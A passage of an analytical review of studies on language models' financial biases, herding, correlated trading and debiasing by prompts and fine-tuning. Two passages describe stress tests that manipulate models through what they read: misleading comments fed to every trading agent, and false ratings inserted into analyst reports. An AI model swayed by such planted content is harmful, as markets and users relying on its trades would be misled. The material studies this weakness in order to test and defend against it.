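| Projecting past prices forward | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Following the crowd | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Selling winners and holding losers | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

On this reading, the share was overpriced by about 3 to begin with. Encouraging the agents to believe that "this time is different" nearly tripled the initial overpricing, and discouraging them from projecting past prices removed three-quarters of it. Instructions about following the crowd made no clear difference.

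Encouraging loss aversion, itself a bias, produced the most accurate price. Loss-averse agents tend to avoid buying an expensive share, and this offset whatever had been pushing the price up. Encouraging the disposition effect also seemed to lower the price, though not by a statistically reliable amount. So a market can reach the right price because two biases cancel, and removing only one of them could make the price less accurate.

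The discouraging instructions may have worked largely because of the set-up. For example, the instruction against momentum told the agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value, which their prompt had already given as 14, but no prompt can give that value for a real share.

Ouyang and Sui also had a DeepSeek model score the agents' written notes for each habit on a scale from 0 to 1. When the price was above 14, the notes scored 0.21 higher for buying in order to resell. They conclude that the agents often knew the share was overpriced and bought it anyway. That is plausible, but some of the difference follows from how the habit is defined, since an agent can hardly write about reselling an overpriced share when the share is not overpriced.

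### Mixing different models

Real markets will contain agents built on different models. In experiments, the sensible ones have sometimes held the others in check. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, mixing GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek V3 led to much less mispricing than GPT-4o mini alone, but some other pairs did as badly as the worse model did alone. Henning and colleagues put six models together in three markets, one of which had a noticeable bubble.

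Saxena and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, putting six different models in one forecasting market and repeating the experiment 50 times. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, formed bubbles in single-model markets, but about half of the mixed markets had a bubble. In six of the 50 mixed markets, the bubble started only after 25 fairly calm periods.

To see how the sensible models had changed their behaviour, Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash did this by predicting what the other agents would forecast. It earned 536 points a period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the value of 60 for longer. It earned only 320 points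 a period and made the swings smaller.

Neither agent showed a bias that a test on a single model would detect, because following a trend that others are creating is profitable. A good result in a market of identical copies is therefore weak evidence of how a model will trade among different traders. Testers should add a market in which most traders are known trend-followers.

### Private information against the crowd

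Herding means setting aside one's own information to do what others are doing. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tests language models for herding by repeating an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

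Traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. A price-setter adjusts the price after each trade. In the first version, the price takes full account of the earlier trades, so a trader should always buy on white and sell on blue. People did this in 46% of decisions and the models in 61%, with individual models ranging from 37% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 98% (Llama 3 70B).

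In the second version, news about the asset arrives only 15% of the time, and only the traders know whether it has. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, against 51% for people, and never herded. Herding would have paid better in 37% of the models' decisions, but Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal rational and suggest that AI traders could mean fewer bubbles.

One of their examples shows why. Earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale, one had abstained, and the price was 62. A trader who knows there is news also knows that almost every earlier trader had a signal, so each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.3. The price-setter suspects that most trades are random, so each purchase multiplies its odds by only about 1.17. After a net three purchases, the odds are about 11.5 to 1 for the trader and 1.6 to 1 for the price-setter.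 A blue signal then cuts the trader's odds to about 5 to 1, which makes the asset worth 83 on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell at 62.

When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Firms will surely give their trading agents similar instructions, so the low herding rate under the plain prompt is a poor guide to how deployed agents would trade.

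The models' good behaviour under the plain prompt also depended on which colour marked good news. When green marked good news and red bad news, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the colours were swapped, they followed their signals 51% of the time and did the opposite of what the signals implied in another 25% of decisions.

Sometimes the best decision depends on a guess about what other agents will do at the same moment. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, studied investors in a mutual fund. Thirty of its 50 investors must choose between taking out 1 now and staying in. With W withdrawals, and θ for the strength of the fund's investments, staying pays

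$$2\theta \times \frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W}$$

The 1.25 accounts for the money the fund loses when it has to sell assets quickly. If θ is 0.6 and nobody else withdraws, staying pays 1.20. If the other 29 all withdraw, it pays 0.79. Everyone should leave if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76, but in between the right choice depends on what the others do.

Thirty copies of DeepSeek R1 chose correctly at both extremes of θ. In the middle range, some left and some stayed, even though they had the same prompt and the temperature was zero. Their written reasoning contained different guesses about the other investors. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all used nearly the same cut-off, close to the one theory predicts. So copies of one model do not always act alike, and it is hard to predict when they will.

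### Trading in step

Independent errors shrink when many agents trade, but errors in common do not. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error across N agents is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The left-hand term disappears as N grows and the right-hand term stays. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. After they removed each model's response to the gap between price and value, a single model's remaining actions had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across models could not bring it below 0.010. Averaging any number of such models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. At the correlation of 0.96 in the live record of Buy calls, averaging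 would reduce it even less.

Ross and colleagues also found that pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. Some of the correlation may also be sensible, because the scenarios varied price trends and analysts' views as well as the gap, and good traders should react to some of these in similar ways.

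Agents that acted alike could make prices more or less accurate, depending on what they had read. Ross and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash models into markets with traders who bought and sold at random, and showed the agents the asset's fair value. The more model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to that value. When the researchers gave every agent eight comments in each period, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the pricing error in markets made up entirely of models rose to five to seven times its normal level. Every order had pushed the price towards the fair value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% of Sonnet's orders did so when they were misleading.

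This case is extreme because the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value. The same problem could still realistically arise among agents that read the same news feeds, and a firm can test for it by planting one false claim in every agent's sources.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds decisions recorded from models into a simulated market and counts how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also cites a finding that ten model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Evidence from real markets is missing. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, considers it plausible that similar agents would all sell at once, but found no studies of their effect on markets at scale. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (November 2026), also a survey, found no study that had applied the standard measures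 of herding to live trading by agents.

A firm that runs many agents could apply one of these measures, the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, to its own records. It takes the gap between the share of traders who bought a given stock and the share who bought across all stocks, then subtracts the gap expected by chance. Suppose 60% of all the agents' trades in a month are purchases, but eight of the ten agents that traded one stock bought it. The gap is 20 percentage points, and ten independent traders would show a gap of about 12 points by chance, so the herding measure is 8. The measure does not distinguish agents that copy each other from agents that react alike to the same news. To separate the two, the firm can replay the month without showing agents each other's trades and see whether the 8 points remain.

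## Finding where a model's biases come from

The tests described so far measure a model's biases but do not show where they come from. Calling a bias "inherited" implies that the model learned it from people's writing or from which answers people preferred.

A model's extrapolation and recency biases have at least five possible explanations. Financial text may contain a lot of trend-following language, which the model learns in pretraining. The people who rate answers during later training may reward forecasts that follow trends. The model may imitate the behaviour described in papers on human bias. It may have a general tendency to continue number patterns, unrelated to how investors behave. Or the bias may come from the prompt, through a slanted document or a user's message.

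Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to both financial text and human raters. They point out that pretraining text includes journalism, analysts' reports, earnings calls and investment forums, and that raters may themselves expect trends to continue. This is a plausible but untested conjecture. They argue that the bias must lie in the model's parameters because prompts fail to remove it, but a tendency to continue number patterns would lie there too. Their success in removing the bias by fine-tuning doesn't show where it came from either, since training can remove a tendency whatever its source.

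Three experiments would help separate the explanations for extrapolation. The first compares a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its chat version. The second trains a model on text without trend-following language. The third gives a model the same numbers with a neutral label, such as rainfall.

| Source of the extrapolation | Base model | Training text without trend language | Neutral label |
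|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-following financial text | Extrapolates | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks |
| Human raters | Extrapolates less than the chat version | Bias stays | Bias probably shrinks |
| Published accounts of human bias | Extrapolates | Bias stays, unless the accounts go too | Bias probably shrinks |
| Habit of continuing number patterns | Extrapolates | Bias stays | Bias stays |

Slanted prompts are not in the table because they cannot explain errors on simulated series, where the prompt contains no opinions to pick up.

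### Pretraining or later training

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made the broadest comparison of the two stages in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on its own set of example answers and three times on the other model's set. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases, mostly by asking about invented business scenarios with and without a misleading element. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, and in some prompts they first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%.

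Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same order in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, and conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

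I'd-say-so certainty isn't warranted by 0.104, which is a loose grouping.

The two models also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here includes architecture as well as the training text. The fine-tuning data were example answers, so the experiment did not involve human raters.

The base models hardly showed some of these biases, such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, fine-tuning moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, the bias kept its direction in most copies of each model. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. But base models do not reliably answer questions, so a score near zero may only mean that their answers were close to random.

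Bini and colleagues conjecture that newer and larger models have more human-like preferences because developers rely more on human feedback to train them. There is some evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's economic preferences. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base Mistral model with copies fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful, honest or all three. The base model invested $6.98 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.40. The harmless copy invested $5 every time, and the other fine-tuned copies also invested less than the base model.

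That supports only half of the conjecture. The training made the model more cautious but not more human, since a group of people would not all invest $5. In tests by Ge and colleagues, training for mathematics instead moved a small Qwen model towards the option with the highest expected payoff, so the direction of the change seems to depend on what the training rewards. It is also unclear why the larger of two sister models should receive more human feedback than the smaller one.

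Memorization could also explain the results by Bini and colleagues, without any influence from raters. Many of their questions are famous, and textbooks give the correct answers to the belief questions but mostly report what the majority chose for the preference questions. A larger model that has retained more of this literature would then look more rational in its beliefs and more human in its preferences. Newly written questions with the same structure would test this idea. Memorization cannot explain everything, because the large models also did better on simulated number series, which no textbook contains.

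### Numbers without words

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) is the closest published test of what causes extrapolation. The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a chat model. Every prompt was a list of 60 numbers with no words. In 100 series, the numbers came from the rising phase of a simulated epidemic, which a public-health measure later reversed. Another 100 series grew in a straight line. Each model continued each list ten times, and the researchers compared the spread of the ten continuations with the series' actual later values.

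The table gives the average error 210 steps ahead, after dropping the most extreme series. Lower is better.

| Series | 70B base | 70B chat | 405B base | 405B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 3,100 | 1.1 million | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Straight line | 6.04 | 7.25 | 5.77 | 5.77 |

A model can produce an error as large as the largest one here just by continuing ordinary growth for too long. A series that grows by 20% a step is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as large after 210 steps. At 16 steps, the four models were still close together.

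Both greater model size and later training made the epidemic forecasts worse. In the smaller model, later training raised the median error by only 19%, but it made errors at least ten times as large in 41% of the series. In the larger model, it raised the median error 34-fold. The prompts did not mention money, so raters' preference for rising share prices seems an unlikely cause. Later training usually makes a model's output less varied, and ten continuations that all follow the growth path would produce such errors. A bare list of numbers is also an unusual prompt for a chat model. Merrill and colleagues warn that their comparison does not separate human feedback from the rest of Meta's later training.

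Their results also bear on the other conjecture by Bini and colleagues, that larger models are better at finding statistical truths. More capable models forecast the epidemics worse (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy across 27 models) but the straight-line series better (+0.61 across 30 models). The two sets of results are compatible. Forecasting a simulated series with a fixed ρ requires only working out the pattern in the data, and a larger model may be better at that but no better at judging whether the pattern will last.

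If financial text taught models to chase trends, a financial label should make them extrapolate more. GPT-4o extrapolated just as strongly when Chen and colleagues relabelled stock returns as cash flow, but both labels are financial. Merrill and colleagues compared unlabelled numbers with named ones. When models saw only the numbers for US house prices up to December 2005, the more capable ones did worse (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and performance). Naming the index and the city removed this pattern, but the models may have remembered the housing crash. Measles data from before the vaccine give a cleaner comparison. When one sentence told the models that the numbers showed a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08.

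For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about these episodes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stabilise them, added "But following the trend...", and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. These correlations compare models with each other and do not measure extrapolation directly. Still, none of the labels made the pattern worse.

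*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gave six models written momentum and contrarian arguments about a trade. All six sided more often with the contrarian view, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. This is evidence against the idea that models simply repeat the prevailing enthusiasm of financial writing. Financial text could still be the source of models' biases, since a model could learn contrarian arguments from investment columns and trend-following from other financial text.

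### Copying what people reportedly do

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human behaviour that they read about, running each model 100 times per condition. In one experiment, they invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is no evidence that people like Tenits more, because they could choose 12 over 11 simply to get the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits, about as strongly as when people had given up value to get them (standardised effects of 0.72 and 0.61).

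The experiment on loss aversion used coin tosses that paid $6 on a win and cost between $2 and $7 on a loss. The model read about an invented study in which participants were either loss-averse or gain-seeking, then chose which tosses to accept. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated the loss-aversion coefficient λ from the point at which the model began to refuse. A model that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 one gets a λ of 1.35, the average of 6/4 and 6/5.

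| Participants in the invented study | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen2.5's λ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen's figures nearly match those of the people described in the prompt. In the loss-averse version, half the participants accepted a $3 loss and most refused a $4 one, which gives a λ of 1.75. In the gain-seeking version, most accepted a $6 loss and refused a $7 one, which gives 0.93. GPT-4o's figures moved in the same direction but much less. Neither model gave the study of 43 people noticeably less weight than the study of 10,583.

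In a further experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih showed the models abstracts of real reviews that, unlike the earlier prompts, present loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's own λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract reporting an average λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after one reporting 1.07. Showing it the full papers had a smaller effect (1.52 and 1.08). Qwen's λ barely changed, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

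The models did copy the participants, but the instructions may have encouraged it. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which described people who dislike losses. This could reasonably be read as a request to answer as those people would. When Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o about all the coin tosses together, it copied the participants only when the gains and losses were equal, where doing so did not lower the expected payoff.

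The experiment also tests text in the prompt, while the explanation concerns text in training. Training text could have a similar effect. *Social Priors* (2026) cites evidence that models can adopt claims from training documents even when the documents mark them as false. But GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 without an abstract is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the model showed almost no loss aversion even though its training text must have included a great many accounts of it.

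Models trained on human writing also don't copy every human bias, and they can evidently end up with errors that people don't make. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on six biases. Anchoring ran in the same direction as in people, but four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. The evidence for a reversal is strong for only one of those four. For loss aversion, it rests on five questions, and the paper hypothesises that training for rational answers taught the models to maximise expected value.

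### Slant that arrives in the prompt

In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested whether models correct slanted views in the documents they read. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, of which 72% rated the share bullish and 0.3% bearish. Each model rated the share from the full report, from the report without the analyst's rating, and from the report with a false rating in its place. The table shows how often the models agreed with the rating in question.

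| Model | Analyst's rating, hidden | Analyst's rating, shown | False rating, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

The false-rating column should be compared with how often each model would have given the false rating without seeing it, and the table gives an upper limit for that. With the rating hidden, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so it could have given the false rating on at most that many. When it saw the false rating, it agreed with it 33.5% of the time. So a single sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens changed at least a fifth of its answers. For GPT-4.1, the change was at least 38 percentage points. Gemma 7B showed no sign of following false ratings.

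The models did little to correct the analysts' optimism, since they mostly agreed with the analysts even when the rating was hidden. When Hu and Zhao also removed every sentence containing strongly opinionated words, the models' accuracy against later returns rose, for example from 33.9% to 35.9% for GPT-4.1. They interpreted this as a sign of more independent reasoning. But they classed 40% of the later returns as neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%, higher than the analysts or any model scored. Removing those sentences may have raised accuracy just by making the models answer "bullish" less often.

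A user's own bias seems to carry over less directly. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models on decisions with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that showed one of nine biases, and scored the strength of each model's bias from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. GPT-4o averaged 0.378, 0.397 and 0.378. A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models, and the biased message usually raised it less than the neutral one did.

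Weerasekara and colleagues also found that a message showing a particular bias did not specifically bring out that bias in the model. However, their score ignores the direction of errors, so an answer that errs in the opposite direction from people counts as equally biased. Part of the rise in the score after a neutral message could therefore come from answers becoming more erratic.

The content of a user's message seems to matter more than how the user reasons. In the pricing tests, when a user named a price, the model often gave the same one. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Agreement* that models working as financial agents lost little accuracy when users contradicted the right answer, but most failed when the prompt included user preferences that conflicted with it.

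### Experiments that would settle it

Nobody seems to have compared the base and chat versions of a model on simulated series with a known ρ. The comparison needs only an open model in both versions, a few thousand lists of 40 plain numbers, and a measure of each version's perceived persistence at several levels of ρ. If the base model's perceived persistence is 0.5 when ρ is 0, the raters did not create the bias, though they could still have strengthened it.

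Training on text without trend-following language is much more expensive, and there seems to be no published experiment of this kind either. Adding text is a cheaper substitute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly to a model's pretraining text. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the models behaved accordingly, and the effect survived later training. An economist could do the same with invented market commentary, giving one copy of a model articles in which gains continue and another articles in which they reverse. Both copies would then forecast the same series of numbers, labelled once as stock returns and once as rainfall.

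If the copies differed only on stock returns, that would show that financial text can cause the bias, but not that it did so in existing models. Only removing the text from the training data can show that. The removal would have to be thorough, because a filter that deleted only excited commentary would leave tables of populations, prices and temperatures, most of which change slowly. A model trained on those tables could learn that the next number is usually close to the last one, and it would then overshoot on stock returns without having read anything about them.

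## Reducing the biases by prompting and by training

A firm that finds one of these biases in its model can reword the prompt, train the model further, alter its internal activity while it runs, or hand the calculation to other software. Rewording the prompt takes almost no effort, so researchers have usually tried it first.

### Telling the model to be rational

Bini and colleagues put one sentence before each question, asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses the "expected utility" framework. Across the twelve models, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was significant only at the 10% level. A sentence asking the models to answer as real-world retail investors lowered the rational share on preference questions by 3.9 points and had no reliable effect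 on belief questions.

The rational-investor sentence also raised, by 11.4 percentage points, the share of answers that the models labelled analytical rather than intuitive. Answers labelled analytical were about 40 points more likely to be rational. The sentence may therefore work by making models calculate more often, though this evidence relies on the models' own labels.

The same idea did not reduce the biases in forecasts. Gao and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On simulated series, b, the slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions, barely moved (from −0.456 to −0.472 at ρ = 0, and from −0.260 to −0.255 at ρ = 1). On real stocks, the weight on the latest month's return rose from 0.394 to 0.430. One possible reason is that an instruction to be rational contains no information about how returns behave.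 A model that associates sophisticated investors with trend-following would follow the instruction by extrapolating.

### Naming the bias

Prompts that named the specific error worked better than general ones. Gao and colleagues added a short paragraph that defined extrapolation bias, mentioned base rates and the possibility of reversion, and told the model to avoid the bias. Chen and colleagues tried four additions to their question about the stock market's direction over the next six months. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, or to avoid human biases in general, made little difference. Asking it to consider an appropriate statistical model helped somewhat. The best prompt was one that GPT-4o had revised using a summary of Greenwood and Shleifer's findings on investor surveys. It included the summary and asked the model to consider whether the recent returns were likely to reverse or persist.

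| Addition to the prompt | Model and task | Weight on the latest return, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sophisticated rational investor" | Qwen3-32B, single stocks, next month | 0.394 | 0.430 | +9% |
| Definition of extrapolation bias and a warning | Qwen3-32B, single stocks, next month | 0.394 | 0.234 | −41% |
| "Consider an appropriate model" | GPT-4o, whole market, next six months | 9.17 | 7.61 | −17% |
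| Summary of research on extrapolation | GPT-4o, whole market, next six months | 9.17 | 6.21 | −32% |

The two models' weights are on different scales, so only the percentage changes are comparable. Even the best result leaves most of the error. The correct weight for single stocks was about −0.05, but the model still used 0.234 after the warning.

The warning had the most effect on persistent simulated series. It moved b from −0.260 to −0.150 at ρ = 1 and from −0.315 to −0.155 at ρ = 0.8, but only from −0.456 to −0.438 at ρ = 0, where the model's forecasts had been furthest from the correct ones. Because b is a poor measure of error size at low ρ, the small change at ρ = 0 is weak evidence about whether the warning reduced the error there.

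The gain in the market test is also uncertain, because the best prompt both reworded the question and added the summary. A smaller weight on the latest month does not necessarily mean better forecasts. The right answer was "up" in nearly every month, so a prompt that pushed GPT-4o from "up" to "no change" after good months would reduce the measured extrapolation but make the forecasts worse.

None of these kinds of additions to the prompt corrected GPT-4o's optimism about single stocks or its overly narrow forecast ranges. Its expected monthly returns were still 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points above the historical average, compared with about 0.6 points under the plain prompt, and its high-end estimates were still too low.

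A lack of textbook knowledge does not explain these failures. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked, listed extrapolation and recency bias among investors' errors and summarised the evidence that short-run returns reverse. It still did not apply this knowledge to the numbers it was given.

### Prompts that do harm

Longer prompts can make a model's answers less rational. Bini and colleagues tried two on their three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities. The first explained how to calculate expected utility in four steps, from listing the possible outcomes to adding up their weighted utilities, and it did not improve on the one-sentence role. The second summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge risk and told the model to avoid those mistakes. This second prompt cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the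 share of human-like answers by about 20.

Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another explanation is that the models copy the behavior they read about, which fits better with the experiment in which GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading an abstract that reported loss aversion in people. The summary described at length what people do and had only one sentence about not doing it. It is less clear why a summary of research helped in the market test, but that summary described investors' expectations as poor predictors and suggested an alternative to consider.

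Prompting can also have unintended effects. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, a choice between two projects with exactly the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion should not affect this choice, but as they told the model to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually switched to the $7 million project. In a separate choice between shares and government bonds, the answers of both Gemma and GPT-5.5, a much newer and larger model, changed in jumps as the requested risk aversion increased.

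The same team asked Gemma to label news alerts about companies as good or bad for the share price, and it labelled 67.6% of them good. When they told it to be less optimistic, it labelled between 0% and 0.2% of them good, which made the labels useless for choosing between stocks.

A tester should therefore check a corrective prompt on cases where the uncorrected model was right. Good test cases for extrapolation are a random walk, where the latest value is the best forecast, and a series with ρ = 0.8, where most of the latest movement should persist. A prompt that makes the model expect reversals everywhere would fail on both.

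### Fine-tuning on correct forecasts

Gao and colleagues argue that correcting a bias stored in a model's parameters requires changing those parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B twice, once for simulated series and once for stock returns.

They began by pairing histories, presented in the same form as the test prompts, with the forecasts a rational forecaster would give. For the simulated data, they generated 128 series at each of the six levels of ρ, which yielded about 30,000 pairs. Because they knew ρ, they could use the true expected value as the answer instead of the value that happened to come next.

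No one knows the expected return of a real stock, so the training answer for real stocks was the return that followed, which matches the expected return only on average. If the best forecast for a stock was 1% but it rose 12%, the model trains on 12%.

The next step was to change the model cheaply. A network like Qwen's consists largely of matrices, and fully retraining 32 billion parameters needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory and can degrade the model's other abilities. Gao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

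$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000, so together they hold 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training adjusts only A and B, and afterwards a single addition merges them into W, so the finished model runs no slower. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

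Gao and colleagues split their data into three sets. They trained the model on the first and used the second, the validation set, to decide when to stop. A model that trains for too long starts to fit accidents of its training examples, so its error on the training data keeps falling while its error on the validation data stops improving. They kept the version with the best validation result, a rule known as early stopping. They used the third set only for the final test. For stocks, the training data ran from 2001 to 2011, the validation data from 2012 to 2015 and the test data from 2016 to 2024. Splitting by date matters because a random split would have put returns from the same month in both the training and test sets.

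### Results on simulated series

After fine-tuning, b was between −0.073 and −0.003 at every level of ρ, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that training corrected the overreaction. The spread (standard deviation) of the forecasts supports this for one-step forecasts but much less for two-step ones. The correct spreads in the table follow from the rule that generated the series.

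| True ρ | b after training | Right spread, one step | Spread after training, one step | Right spread, two steps | Spread after training, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.073 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 26.5 |

The one-step improvement is large. At ρ = 0 the spread fell from 18.9 to 4.0, so the typical error fell from about 27.5 to 20.4, where 20 is the lowest possible. The model was not told ρ, so it seems to have learned to infer it, at least roughly, from the 40 values.

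The two-step forecasts still varied far too much when ρ was low. They were also about 6 units too high on average at the three lowest levels of ρ, compared with 2 to 3 units before training.

These poor two-step forecasts help to explain why b looks so good. At ρ = 0, the next value is unrelated to any forecast, so b depends only on the forecasts themselves. If the one-step and two-step forecasts are also unrelated to each other, then

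$$b = -\frac{4.0^2}{4.0^2 + 12.1^2} \approx -0.10$$

which is close to the reported −0.073. Had the two-step forecasts been perfect, they would all have been 0, every revision would have equalled the one-step forecast, and b would have been −1. A better model would have scored worse. The evidence that fine-tuning worked is the fall in the spread, not the change in b.

### Results on stock returns

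The model's weights on past returns changed sign after training. The table compares the weights before and after training with those in actual returns over the same test period, for the months that Gao and colleagues report.

| Month of the past return | Before training | After training | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.394 | −0.120 | −0.048 |
| 1 month earlier | 0.111 | −0.062 | −0.020 |
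| 2 months earlier | 0.035 | −0.037 | −0.026 |
| 3 months earlier | 0.038 | −0.022 | −0.017 |
| 5 months earlier | 0.027 | −0.011 | −0.009 |
| 7 months earlier | 0.018 | −0.012 | −0.038 |
| 9 months earlier | 0.024 | −0.002 | −0.008 |
| 11 months earlier | 0.025 | −0.005 | −0.019 |

Gao and colleagues interpret this as the model learning that returns tend weakly to reverse. However, the model expects too much reversal. Its weight on the latest month went from 0.442 too high to 0.072 too low, so the error is now about a sixth as large and in the opposite direction. The remaining gap is nearly three standard errors of the estimate for actual returns, so it is probably real. The cause may be that reversal was stronger in 2001–2011, the years the model was trained on.

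The fine-tuned model's weights on the longer lags are a problem if momentum is real. Suppose a stock beat the others by 50 percentage points, spread evenly over the eleven months before the latest one. By the usual evidence for momentum, it should do slightly better than average next month. The seven longer lags in the table alone lower the model's forecast for it by about 0.7 points. Actual returns in 2016–2024 showed no momentum either, so the test period doesn't count against the model. But a firm that wanted forecasts that fit the longer record would not choose these weights.

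Forecasts became somewhat more useful after training. Before training, a forecast ten percentage points higher was associated with a return 0.7 points lower in the following month. After training, it was associated with a return 1.4 points higher (t = 2.26). Correctly scaled forecasts would give a figure of ten points, so the forecasts still exaggerate differences between stocks about sevenfold. The 1.4 is as fragile as the earlier figure because it again compares each stock with its own nine-year average, and Gao and colleagues don't report a result without that comparison for the fine-tuned model.

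Training made the average forecast worse, raising it from 1.1% a month, which matched the average return, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year compounded. Gao and colleagues list the figure without discussing it. A plausible cause is the way a language model writes numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches it how probable each piece of text is, and at temperature zero it always writes the most probable next piece. Since stocks rise in more months than they fall, a plus sign is usually more probable than a minus sign, and the digits that follow a plus sign describe a typical gain, not the average of gains and losses.

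Gao and colleagues do not report an average forecast error, but a rough calculation from their figures puts the typical error at about 10.1 percentage points before fine-tuning and 9.3 after it. Forecasting 1.1% for every stock in every month would have given an error of 8.9 points. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the model's extra error relative to this constant forecast, but the model still did slightly worse.

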